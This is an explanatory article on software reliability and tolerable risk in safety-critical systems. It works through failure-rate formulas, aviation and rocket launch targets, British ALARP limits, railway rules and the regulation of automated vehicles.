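# Software reliability requirements in safety-critical systems

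## What it means for software to have a failure rate

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can injure or kill people, such as the programs that move airliners' control surfaces, shut down reactors, keep trains apart and set radiotherapy doses. The engineers and regulators responsible for these systems work with numerical reliability targets, which can be very strict. A typical target for flight control is one failure in a billion hours. Unlike a pump, a program doesn't wear out, and it will do the same thing every time it starts from the same state and receives the same input. Some engineers therefore hold that a failure rate for software is meaningless, and the field's main standards differ on this point.

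### Fault, failure, hazard and harm

IEC (2004), the International Electrotechnical Commission's introductory guide to IEC 61508, its general standard for electronic safety systems, uses the example of a machine with a rotating blade. The blade sits under a hinged cover that an operator lifts to clean the machine. Once the cover has risen 5 mm, a circuit must cut the motor's power and apply a brake so that the blade stops within one second. Suppose a small program does this job instead, reading a switch on the cover and controlling the motor and brake.

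Suppose also that the programmer made a mistake, and the program ignores the cover switch while anyone holds down the start button. This mistake is a fault, a defect that can cause a failure. It may stay in the code for years without effect, because people rarely hold the button and lift the cover at the same time. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues call a fault active when it produces an error, meaning a wrong state inside the system, and dormant otherwise. Now suppose a toolbox leans on the button while the operator lifts the cover. The program treats the cover as shut, which is the error, and the brake stays off. This is a failure because the system does not do what is needed of it at that moment.

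A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to injury or death, such as a blade spinning under an open cover. Harm is the injury itself, which in IEC's account could be a bruise or the loss of a hand. A hazard doesn't always lead to harm, since the operator may notice the noise and step back. Some failures create no hazard. For example, a program that stops the blade while the cover is shut has failed, but this only annoys the operator.

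### Reliability, availability and safety

Reliability is continuity of correct service, measured as the probability that a system will run without failing for a stated time under stated conditions. Availability is readiness for service, measured as the share of time in which the system can do its job. Safety concerns consequences. The IEC defines it as freedom from unacceptable risk of injury or damage to health.

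A system can be safe without being available. When a signalling computer crashes and every train on the line halts, the passengers are late but unharmed. A more worrying case is software that is reliable but unsafe. Engineers normally judge software against its written specification, and software can carry out a dangerous specification perfectly. In 1993 an Airbus A320 overran the runway at Warsaw. Its ground spoilers and thrust reversers, which slow the aircraft after touchdown, deployed late because a requirement held them back until both main landing gear struts registered weight on the wheels. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, list that requirement as a contributing factor. They also cite the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which the software correctly followed requirements that led to full nose-down trim after a sensor failed.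 By their account, no airliner has been lost in passenger service because software developed to the aviation standard failed to implement its requirements correctly.

Avižienis and colleagues define failure in a way that includes these cases, because a service can fail when its specification does not adequately describe the system's purpose. A failure rate for the software alone, measured against its specification, excludes them. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues for quantifying software reliability but accepts that testing does not cover cases where the original requirements are wrong.

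### Random and systematic failure

Failure rates work well for hardware. Nobody can predict when a particular relay will stick, but the average rate across thousands of relays is steady enough to measure. IEC 61508 calls this random hardware failure and attributes it to degradation of the hardware. Morgan (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, found this definition incomplete, citing stray photons that corrupt a bit in memory. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, cover such cases by counting damage from radiation and electromagnetic fields as physical failure, along with wear and breakage.

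*Systematic failure* (2014), an entry in Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary, defines a systematic failure as one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause". Only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the documentation removes it. Hardware can also fail this way if its designer made a mistake, but software faults can cause only systematic failures. Replacing a worn relay fixes the problem, but a new copy of the blade program contains the same mistake about the start button, and a second computer running the program alongside the first will fail at the same moment.

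### Is software simply correct or incorrect?

If software fails only because of mistakes already in it, it seems to be either right or wrong, with nothing in between for a probability to measure. Daniels and Tudor remark that an engineer who wants a reliability figure for the software component tends not to be satisfied with "a '1' or a '0'". Butler and Finelli, who do not object to statistical methods, agree that a program is either correct or incorrect when considered purely as a text to compare with its specification, and that software reliability is meaningless to that extent.

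They reply that a program in use runs inside a larger system, and its inputs arrive in an order that nobody can fully predict. Ashmore describes the usual picture, an urn full of balls. Each ball is an input, and the mix of balls matches the mix of inputs that the software will meet in service. The balls that trigger a fault are black. The set of black balls is fixed, and drawing one always produces a failure, but nobody knows when the next one will be drawn. A probability can describe that uncertainty. For the blade machine, each lift of the cover is a draw, and the black balls are the lifts that happen while something is pressing the button.

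*The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) calls the usual contrast between random and systematic failures very misleading. A systematic fault causes a failure whenever its triggering conditions occur, but the timing of those conditions is still unpredictable, so the same probabilistic measures suit both kinds of failure. Even this determinism is hard to see in practice, because many software failures depend on what other programs on the same computer are doing and are hard to reproduce.

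Software faults differ widely in how often they cause failures. Littlewood reproduces data that Adams collected on nine IBM products, in which about a third of the faults would each appear only once in some 5,000 years of running. The most visible faults, at most about one percent of the total, appeared about every 19 months. A program's failure rate is in effect the combined rate of all its remaining faults under a given pattern of use. Littlewood points out that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and Daniels and Tudor cite the Ariane 5 rocket, where a small change in operating conditions from Ariane 4 had catastrophic effects on the software's behaviour. A failure rate is therefore incomplete without an operational profile, which describes the mix and frequency of inputs and conditions in real use.

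The reply succeeds on the question of meaning, but it does not show that anyone can measure the number, and the standards differ on that point. RTCA, which publishes the airborne software standard DO-178C, warns in a passage quoted by Daniels and Tudor that developing software to one of its levels "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate". IEC recommends probabilistic testing, but in *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the third edition of IEC 61508, it concedes that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". It nevertheless allows a developer who has met all the standard's requirements to claim the numerical target.

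### Powers of ten and nines

Because the probabilities are small, engineers write them as powers of ten, so 10⁻³ is 0.001, or one in a thousand, and 10⁻⁹ is one in a billion. They also count the "nines" in the success rate. A success rate of 99.9 percent is three nines and leaves a failure probability of 10⁻³, while nine nines leave 10⁻⁹. A count of nines is useful only if readers know what the percentage measures. For a protective device, it can be the share of occasions when the device works when needed. For a website, it can be the share of time the site is up, in which case 99.9 percent allows almost nine hours of downtime a year.

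Ashmore gives a practical reason for wanting even a rough failure figure for software. For example, a system might fail if component C fails, or if software A and its mechanical backup B both fail. B fails with probability 10⁻² and C with probability 10⁻⁵. One common approach gives A an implausibly small figure, such as 10⁻³¹, which makes C seem like the first thing to improve. But if the best figure anyone can justify for A is 10⁻², then A and B fail together with probability 10⁻⁴, assuming they fail independently. That is ten times the probability that C fails, so improving A or B would make the system more reliable than improving C would.

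### The basic formula

Let p be the probability that the software fails on a single input. It gets through one input with probability 1 − p and through n inputs in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability of at least one failure in n inputs is whatever remains:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

When p is small and n is large, an exponential gives almost the same answer:

P ≈ 1 − e^(−np)

If software fails on each input independently with probability p = 10⁻³, the probability of at least one failure in n = 1,000 inputs is 0.6323 by the exact formula, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, and 0.6321 by the approximation, 1 − e⁻ⁿᵖ. A one-in-a-thousand failure therefore has about a 37% chance of not appearing in a thousand tries. When np is well below 1, both formulas give roughly np.

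The exponential form also converts the probability of failure per input, p, into a failure rate per hour. If the software receives K inputs an hour for t hours, then n = Kt, and the failure rate is Kp. Butler and Finelli work through a case in which a system must have no more than a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At ten inputs a second, the software receives 360,000 inputs, so its probability of failure on each one must be no more than about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵.

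All of this assumes that p stays the same from one input to the next and that the outcome on one input does not affect the outcome on another. Statisticians call such a series of trials a Bernoulli process. Daniels and Tudor challenge these assumptions with good examples. A program that adds one to a 16-bit counter on each run may work 65,535 times and then fail on the next run, when the counter wraps round to zero. A program that mishandles 29 February, started on 1 March 2016, would have run for 35,040 hours without trouble and then failed on 29 February 2020. They also observe that running a million copies for an hour each gives no confidence that any one copy will survive a second hour, although the arithmetic treats those hours as equal to a million hours on one machine.

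Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, call the leap-year case a textbook mistake because the date is an input and the tester failed to sample the dates on which the system would run. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, argues that the example of the counter depends on the definition of a trial. If the computer clears its memory before each trial, the counter always starts from zero and earlier runs cannot affect later ones. If it does not, the trials are not independent and the formula does not apply.

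These answers justify the mathematics, but engineers still have to show that the independence assumption fits their system. An aircraft cannot clear its flight computer's memory between readings, and readings a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so assuming independence there needs justification. For such cases, Littlewood and Strigini mention more general models that let p vary, and guidance on software with memory that they wrote for the European Space Agency in 1997. On simpler systems, the two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Daniels and Tudor allow that the assumption might hold for a software interlock that keeps no memory of past events, which reasonably describes the program guarding the blade. Littlewood and Strigini find it plausible for reactor protection systems, where a year may pass between demands.

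### Per hour or per demand

Some safety functions rarely have to act. A reactor protection system, for example, intervenes only when conditions in the reactor become abnormal. The natural measure for such a function is its probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it fails when called upon. Other functions, such as flight control and the speed control of a machine, operate continuously. A failure there matters as soon as it happens, so engineers use the failure rate, the expected number of failures per hour of operation.

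IEC 61508 measures failure differently depending on how often a safety function is called on to act. Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) describes three modes of operation. A low-demand function acts only on demand and no more than once a year. A high-demand function also acts only on demand, but more often. A continuous function keeps the equipment safe as part of normal operation. The standard applies probability of failure on demand (PFD) to low-demand functions and a failure rate per hour to the other two. Each measure has its own scale of safety integrity levels, which are four bands of required dependability. If an operator lifts the blade's cover every day, the interlock is a high-demand function, so its target is a rate per hour even though it acts only when the cover moves.

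One device may need both measures. Ladkin describes a simplified reactor shutdown device that must issue a command when an input line stays high for a set time. Failing to issue it is a failure on demand, which removes a protection against an accident. The device might also issue the command when nothing is wrong, which reduces the reactor's availability. Since this could happen at any moment, Ladkin treats it as a process in continuous time.

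Real requirements come in all these forms. Littlewood gives 10⁻³ per demand for the software-based primary protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, and 10⁻⁹ per flight hour as an example for aircraft flight control. A planned American air traffic control system instead had an availability goal of no more than three seconds of expected downtime a year, or about 99.99999% availability. The first two figures are in different units, so they don't mean that aircraft software must be a million times better than reactor software. At one demand a year, a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻³ means one failed demand every thousand years on average, or about 10⁻⁷ per hour.

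## Deciding whether 99.9 percent is enough

A supplier who describes a control system as 99.9 percent reliable tells the buyer very little. The figure could mean one failure per thousand hours, flights, demands or sensor readings. Depending on the unit, the system might fail every two minutes or once in 10,000 years.

### Four readings of the same figure

An availability of 99.9 percent allows 8.76 hours of downtime a year, which could come as one long outage or as 86 seconds every day. If a signalling computer stops the trains whenever it crashes, passengers might prefer the short daily outages. On an aircraft that cannot fly without its flight control computers, a single 86-second outage could kill everyone on board.

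Suppose instead that one flight in a thousand ends in an accident. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted 38.7 million flights in 2025 (IATA, 2026), so this rate would mean 38,700 accidents a year, or 106 a day. There were actually 51, about 760 times fewer. Eight were fatal, and the rest included accidents such as tail strikes that badly damaged the aircraft. Over the five years to 2025, airlines had one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights, so about 99.99998 percent of flights avoided one. These figures cover every cause of accidents, including weather and ground handling, so software can account for only part of them. A software failure also need not cause an accident, and 38,700 failures a year might do little harm if the crew can easily handle them.

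If a system is 99.9 percent reliable per hour, its failure rate is 10⁻³ per hour. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American airliners, accepts a probability of around 10⁻³ per flight hour only for minor failures, which might slightly increase the crew's workload or cause passengers some discomfort. For catastrophic failures, which normally destroy the aircraft and kill many people, the probability must be 10⁻⁹ or less, at least a million times lower. Regulators derived that limit from historical accident rates. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would have 3,000 failures a year at 10⁻³ per hour, and one every 333 years on average at 10⁻⁹.

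Reliability of 99.9 percent is least adequate when it is measured per input. A control loop that runs ten times a second processes a thousand inputs in 100 seconds, so it fails every 100 seconds on average, or 36 times an hour. Its chance of completing an hour without a failure is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. Developers quote this kind of per-input accuracy for image-recognition software. A single bad command may do no harm if a good one replaces it a tenth of a second later. However, Butler and Finelli point out that a fault can also corrupt the program's internal state, which may spoil later outputs.

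### Converting between inputs, hours and missions

The formula P ≈ 1 − e^(−np) can also turn a flight's allowed failure probability P into a limit p on each of its n inputs. For Butler and Finelli's ten-hour flight, at ten inputs a second, the steps are:

1. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, so n = 10 × 36,000 = 360,000 inputs.
2. Solving the formula for p gives p = −ln(1 − P) / n.
3. With P = 10⁻⁹, the term −ln(1 − P) is almost exactly P, so p ≈ 10⁻⁹ / 360,000.
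4. The result is p ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵.

A program that handles 99.9 percent of its inputs correctly misses this requirement by a factor of 360 billion.

Whether 99.9 percent is enough depends heavily on the input rate. Butler and Finelli also consider a slow system that receives one input a minute and must fail no more than 10⁻⁹ times an hour. Its probability of failure per input must be no more than 10⁻⁹ / 60, or about 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹. At ten inputs a second, the same hourly requirement would be 600 times stricter per input.

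A requirement of 10⁻⁹ failures per flight is also easy to confuse with one of 10⁻⁹ per hour, but for a ten-hour flight it is ten times stricter. The table gives the expected number of failures for several requirements, assuming a steady failure rate and ten inputs a second.

| Stated figure | Per input | Per hour | Per ten-hour flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ per input | 10⁻³ | 36 | 360 |
| 10⁻³ per hour | 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻² |
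| 10⁻³ per flight | 2.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁸ |
| 10⁻⁹ per flight | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁹ |

Dividing the probability of a failure by the length of the flight makes sense only if the failure can happen at any point in the flight. A function that matters only at landing might fail on one flight in 100 million. Over a ten-hour flight, division gives 10⁻⁹ per hour, which seems to meet the target for catastrophic failures. A longer flight would lower the figure further, although each landing would be just as dangerous. The FAA therefore advises manufacturers to divide the probability per flight of such a failure by one hour, whatever the flight's length. The result is 10⁻⁸ per hour, ten times the target.

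### When one failure in a thousand is enough

A protective system can have a much weaker target because it has to work only when something else has gone wrong. Suppose a plant needs an emergency shutdown once in ten years on average, and the shutdown software fails on one demand in a thousand. The rate of failed shutdowns is the product of the two:

0.1 demands a year × 10⁻³ failures per demand = 10⁻⁴ failures a year

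At this rate, a plant would have one failed shutdown every 10,000 years on average. A failure could still happen at any time, and the chance of at least one over a 40-year plant life is about 0.4 percent. An operator with 100 such plants should expect one failure per century. Whether that is acceptable depends on the consequences of a failed shutdown.

Much of the safety here comes from how rarely the plant needs a shutdown. If the plant were less stable and needed one every month, the same software would fail about once in 83 years. The FAA likewise considers both the probability of an event such as a cargo fire and the reliability of the system that protects the aircraft against it.

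The multiplication is valid only if the software is no more likely to fail during an emergency than at other times. A broken sensor could cause an emergency by disrupting the plant's normal controls, and also prevent a shutdown by sending the shutdown software false normal readings. The FAA lists sensors that feed several systems among the possible common causes of failure.

### The American rule for rocket launches

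US law uses the 99.9 percent figure for a protective system of this sort. A rocket that strays off course could hit a town, so many rockets have a flight safety system that ends the flight first, for example by shutting down the engines or breaking up the vehicle. FAA (2026) announced in March that all US launch licensing now comes under Part 450 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. As of August 2026, the eCFR's *Safety Requirements* requires a "highly reliable" flight safety system to have a design reliability of 0.999 at 95 percent confidence. This applies separately to the equipment on the rocket and to any equipment elsewhere that the system uses. The older rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) also required 0.999 at 95 percent confidence.

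The confidence level means, roughly, that if the true reliability were below 0.999, evidence as good as the operator's would appear less than 5 percent of the time. Operators support the claim with design work, analysis and testing. The FAA accepts tailored versions of two existing range-safety standards for this purpose, according to the Launch and Reentry License Requirements Improvement Aerospace Rulemaking Committee's *Recommendation Report* (2026).

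Part 450 sets no separate failure rate for software. The operator must identify any software that could endanger the public, rate how critical it is, and verify that it meets its safety requirements. A team independent of the developers must test the safety-critical parts.

A reliability of 0.999 can be enough for a flight safety system because most rockets never need it. Suppose one launch in 20 goes astray, the system fails to stop one stray rocket in a thousand, and each unstopped rocket causes one casualty on average. The expected number of casualties is 1/20 × 1/1,000 × 1, or 5 × 10⁻⁵ per launch. Part 450 limits expected public casualties to 10⁻⁴ per launch, so half the limit remains for other risks, such as debris from the rockets that the system does stop. But if stopping a rocket requires both onboard and ground equipment, and each fails one time in a thousand, the risk doubles to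 about 10⁻⁴, which leaves almost no room for those other risks.

Other requirements limit the risk further. No member of the public may face more than a one-in-a-million chance of becoming a casualty from a launch. Operators must set hazard areas for aircraft, and warn people about danger zones or clear the zones where necessary. They must also allow for failure of the flight safety system in their risk calculations.

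The 0.999 requirement also depends on severity. For each foreseeable way the rocket could fail, the operator estimates the expected number of casualties in areas it does not control, assuming the failure happens. If the estimate exceeds 0.01 and the operator relies on ending the flight to protect the public, it needs a system that meets the 0.999 requirement. Between 0.001 and 0.01, it can use a "Reduced Reliability Flight Safety System" (Federal Register, 2025), which has design and testing requirements but no numerical reliability target. At 0.001 or below, the operator does not need to be able to end the flight to guard against a disaster with many casualties, though it may still need that ability to meet the overall limit.

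These rules may soon change. Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026) describes three proposals that are open for comment until 9 December. One would let operators switch the abort capability off for one phase of flight and back on for a later one, but none would alter the 0.999 figure. A larger overhaul is due in 2027, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Supercharges American Dominance in Commercial Space*. The rulemaking committee also wants operators to be able to consider other safeguards when rating how critical a piece of software is.

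Because the casualty limit applies to each launch, the total risk grows with the number of launches. *US moves to cut more rocket launch regs* (Novelly, 2026) reports that the US government is aiming for 10,000 licensed launches a year by 2035. At that rate, if every launch just met the limit, one public casualty would be expected each year. With the failure rates in the example above, a flight safety system would fail to stop a stray rocket once every two years on average.

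### Questions to ask of a quoted percentage

Suppose the maker of the machine with the rotating blade says that its cover interlock is 99.9 percent reliable. The buyer should first ask whether this means per lift of the cover, per hour of running or per reading of the switch. If it means per lift, the buyer then needs to know how often the cover is lifted. An operator who lifts it four times a day for 250 days a year makes 1,000 lifts, so the interlock will fail about once a year.

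One failure a year might seem tolerable to a single workshop, but the maker also has to consider the size of the fleet. Across 500 such machines, a blade would keep spinning under an open cover about twice every working day. Severity matters just as much, because a blade that can take off a hand needs a far better interlock than one that can only bruise it.

The remaining safeguards determine how many of these failures injure someone. The operator may hear the blade and step back, or a separate switch may cut the power. The switch helps much less if its signal goes through the same faulty program.

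Finally, the buyer should ask whether failures cluster. The interlock's program ignores the cover switch while something holds down the start button. If one workshop in a thousand keeps a toolbox leaning on that button, the interlock could fail on every lift there and never anywhere else, and the maker's average would still be 99.9 percent.

Failures can also cluster in time, which matters most in fast control loops. Suppose a loop runs ten times a second and gives a wrong command on 0.1 percent of its inputs, but harm occurs only after three wrong commands in a row. If the errors are independent, this will happen about once in three years of continuous running. However, consecutive readings are often nearly identical, so an input that triggers a fault may persist. If the errors come in one-second bursts of ten, the same error rate causes harm about every 17 minutes.

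## Deciding how much risk of harm is tolerable

An interlock that fails once a year may be good enough or far too dangerous, depending on how many injuries people will tolerate. Regulators, legislators and courts, rather than engineers, usually set that limit or a rule for finding it, and engineers then use it to calculate how often the software may fail. Some rules cap a person's yearly risk of death, while others compare the new system with what it replaces or weigh the cost of making it safer.

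### Britain's limits and the ALARP test

The best-known limits come from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) sorts risks by a person's chance of dying from an activity in a given year.

| Yearly risk of death to one person | Region | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Unacceptable | The activity stops or becomes safer, save in exceptional cases |
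| Between those limits and 1 in a million | Tolerable | The operator must keep looking for reasonable improvements |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable | The operator usually has to do no more than keep the risk there |

These numbers are guidelines, and most industries do much better than the upper limits. The head of the Health and Safety Commission said that risks "cannot, and should not, be eliminated", according to EHS Today's report on the launch, *Agency Defines 'Unacceptable', 'Tolerable' and 'Negligible' Risks*.

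*Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, objects to the way industry uses such targets. An analyst can easily give one hazard the whole allowance, for instance. The limit for workers covers everything at work that could kill them, so if ten machines each posed the full 1 in 1,000 risk, a worker who used them all would face a risk of about 1 in 100.

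In the middle region, the operator must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The test comes from a 1949 judgment, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* reproduces. The mine owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and could leave the risk unreduced only if these were grossly disproportionate to it. Neither the courts nor HSE have given a formula for what counts as grossly disproportionate, but HSE expects operators to accept a higher ratio of cost to benefit when the risk to an individual is higher or a major accident would be worse.

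Established good practice settles many decisions without calculation. When a calculation is needed, the rule in UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a pipeline industry summary of HSE's view, is that an operator can reject a measure if its cost divided by its benefit exceeds a "disproportion factor". According to a later UKOPA presentation (2006), this factor is rarely more than about 30.

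Take the plant from the previous section, where the shutdown software fails when needed once in 10,000 years on average. Suppose each failure kills five workers, and the 20 workers who share the shifts each spend a quarter of the year in danger. Each worker's risk is then 10⁻⁴ × 0.25, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ a year, which is in the tolerable region. For £200,000, the operator could add a separate hard-wired shutdown circuit that would prevent 90 percent of these failures over the plant's 40-year life:

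1. The circuit prevents 0.9 × 10⁻⁴ × 40 = 0.0036 failed shutdowns.
2. At five deaths each, that is 0.018 deaths.
3. If preventing one death is worth £2 million, the benefit is £36,000.
4. The cost is about 5.6 times the benefit.

The circuit would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. The operator would have to install it at a disproportion factor of 10 but not at a factor of 3. A £2 million redesign with the same effect would cost 56 times its benefit, and few regulators would insist on it.

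### The railway rules

Railways often set tolerable risk by comparison with existing systems. The French rule GAMAB, short for *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("overall at least as good"), requires a new transport system to be at least as safe overall as an equivalent existing one. Designers can therefore accept more risk in one area if they reduce it enough in another. For example, a driverless metro may have more accidents at its doors if a reduction in collisions compensates for them.

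European law has a similar starting point. A European Commission decision (EUR-Lex) called for a first set of common railway safety targets to ensure that no member state's current safety performance declined. *Is it safe enough* (Van Veen, 2014) describes a method that treats the present situation as safe and is compulsory for assessing changes to a railway. The railway can show that a new risk is acceptable by following codes of practice, comparing the system with a similar one, or estimating the risk explicitly.

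GAMAB compares a new system with the one it replaces, but the result depends on how risk is measured. Suppose an old rail line carries 50 million passengers a year and has one death every two years. If its replacement carries 100 million, it could have one death a year and be as safe per journey, yet twice as many people would die. GAMAB is also of little use for a system that has no predecessor, and if the old system was dangerous, it can allow the new one to be just as dangerous.

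The rule of minimum endogenous mortality (MEM), which the European railway standard EN 50126 describes, avoids the need for a predecessor. It starts from the age group least likely to die from technology in the broad sense, including transport, machines and sport but excluding disease. For children aged 5 to 15 in developed countries, the standard puts this rate at 2 × 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year. A new system must not add noticeably to it. On the assumption that a person is exposed to about 20 technical systems, each one gets a twentieth:

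2 × 10⁻⁴ / 20 = 10⁻⁵ deaths per person per year

The matching limits are 10⁻⁴ for serious injuries and 10⁻³ for light ones. MEM gives engineers a definite number, but it is partly a convention. The figure of 20 systems is an assumption that nobody checked by counting, and children's death rates in rich countries have since fallen well below the starting figure. Unlike ALARP, MEM also gives no reason to improve a system that already meets the limit.

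### A hundred deaths at once

All the limits so far concern individual risk, the risk to one person. Two chemical plants can expose each of their neighbours to the same individual risk even if one has three neighbours and the other has 3,000. Societal risk accounts for this difference by measuring how often an accident could kill many people at once. HSE regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than once in 5,000 years.

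Some rules become stricter as the number of deaths rises. The Dutch guide value for hazardous sites limits accidents that kill N or more people to a frequency of 10⁻³ / N² per year. Accidents with ten deaths may therefore happen at most once in 100,000 years, and those with 100 deaths at most once in ten million. This allows 10⁻⁴ expected deaths a year in the first case and a tenth as many, 10⁻⁵, in the second. A neutral rule would make the limit proportional to 1 / N, so that expected deaths stayed the same.

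Supporters of the stricter rule argue that a disaster does harm beyond the deaths. It can overwhelm hospitals, destroy a community or make the public abandon a useful technology. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* mentions public reaction to a major disaster as one reason society may want tighter control. Opponents answer that a hundred separate deaths are just as bad for the victims and their families as a hundred deaths at once, and that money spent on preventing one rare disaster might save more people elsewhere. Both arguments are reasonable, but if an analysis already includes the wider damage, adding a stricter limit counts that damage twice.

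Software blurs the distinction between many small accidents and one large one. If a faulty update causes a hundred cars to kill one person each on the same night, the police will record a hundred separate accidents. A societal limit based only on deaths per crash would not account for their shared cause.

### The legal tests for driverless vehicles

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU. It defines "unreasonable risk" as a higher overall risk to occupants and other road users than a manually driven vehicle would pose in comparable services and situations. Manufacturers propose their own acceptance criteria. In a footnote, the regulation suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, but manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that it leads to no unreasonable risk.

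The suggested rate is one death in ten million hours, or in 500 million km at an average of 50 km/h. It is a hundred times higher than aviation's 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, but the aviation figure applies to each type of catastrophic failure, while the road figure covers all deaths. A passenger who rode for an hour a day and bore all the risk would have a 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ chance of dying each year. That is within HSE's limit for the public but nearly four times the MEM limit.

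Total deaths also grow with the size of the fleet. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* cites International Energy Agency figures of 8,000 robotaxis in China and the United States in 2025, and a forecast of 700,000 to three million in 40 to 80 major cities by 2035. If each ran for 12 hours a day at 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, the 2025 fleet would cause three or four deaths a year and the 2035 fleet between about 300 and 1,300.

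Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles but sets no numerical limit on risk. The principles must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and for roads to be safer than they would be without such vehicles.

The United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted a similar standard on 24 June 2026. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) says the standard's central principle is that a system must be free from unreasonable safety risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. The forum put the same requirements into two instruments, which GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rules, lists as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26.

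Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. It was not yet in force in early December 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules were expected to take effect in roughly a month, but the United Nations' formal notice (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. The other instrument belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China. Each of those countries must still decide through its own procedures how much of the text to adopt, as NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains.

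*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, found no quantitative performance requirements in the draft. Manufacturers must instead present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe, and then monitor the vehicles in service. They must also explain what they mean by a competent and careful driver. A proposed amendment in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would allow several approaches without treating any as better by default. The tolerable level of risk therefore depends partly on the manufacturer's argument and on how hard the authorities question it.

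### Is it enough to match human drivers?

A self-driving car that is only as safe as the average human driver adds no deaths overall, and it may bring other benefits, such as mobility for people who cannot drive. But some human drivers are much more dangerous than others. Suppose drunk or reckless drivers do 10 percent of the driving and cause 40 percent of the deaths. Everyone else then has a death rate two-thirds of the average, and a careful driver who switched to the self-driving car would face 50 percent more risk.

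The EU's figure of 10⁻⁷ comes from aggregate accident data and does not reflect competent and careful driving, according to guidance for manufacturers from the JRC, the European Commission's research centre. The regulation requires manufacturers to consider such driving where data exist. The British and UN standards exclude the worst drivers, but this makes the benchmark harder to measure because accident databases do not classify drivers by how carefully they drive.

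An average can also hide a change in who dies. An automated vehicle might protect its passengers better than a human driver would but kill more cyclists, leaving the total number of deaths unchanged. Manufacturers can reply that reporting deaths by type of road user would expose such a shift without requiring a lower total. JRC adds that the public accepts crashes by automated vehicles less readily than crashes by human drivers, and suggests that manufacturers could tighten their criteria over time. Public dislike alone is a weak reason for a stricter limit. A better reason is that a software fault is present in every copy of the software, whereas a driver's mistake is usually limited to that driver.

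### Imposed and chosen risks

HSE tolerates ten times as much risk for workers as for the public. The usual defence is that workers get wages and training in return for the risk and can leave, whereas people living beside a plant may get nothing from it. HSE likewise noted in 1992 that people arguably accept some risks more readily than others, in a paper on the tolerability of nuclear risk that ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, still publishes.

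The distinction is less clear in practice. A worker with no other job offer hardly chooses the danger, and a neighbour may have moved in knowing about the plant. Critics also object that a worker's death is no less bad than a neighbour's. Defenders can agree, because the stricter limit for neighbours is based on who benefits and who consented, not on whose life is worth more. ALARP gives the worker some further protection, since the employer must keep reducing the risk even when it is already below the limit.

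A robotaxi imposes voluntary risk on its passengers, who chose to ride, and involuntary risk on nearby pedestrians. The European Commission therefore forbids manufacturers from prioritizing the protection of people inside the vehicle over that of people outside. Under this rule, manufacturers cannot sell passengers extra safety that puts pedestrians in more danger, but the rule does not set a stricter risk limit for pedestrians than for passengers.

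### The cost of waiting

A strict standard can cause deaths if it delays a safer technology. Suppose a region has 1,000 road deaths a year, and automated vehicles could take over a tenth of the traffic, which accounts for 100 of them. Delaying the vehicles by five years would result in 100 more deaths if they are 20 percent safer than the traffic they replace, but would prevent 100 deaths if they are 20 percent more dangerous.

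The argument for deploying the vehicles quickly is therefore only as strong as the evidence that they are safer, and much of that evidence comes from using them. Opponents add that lower speed limits or better brakes on ordinary cars could save some of the same lives in the meantime, and that an early disaster could set the technology back by years.

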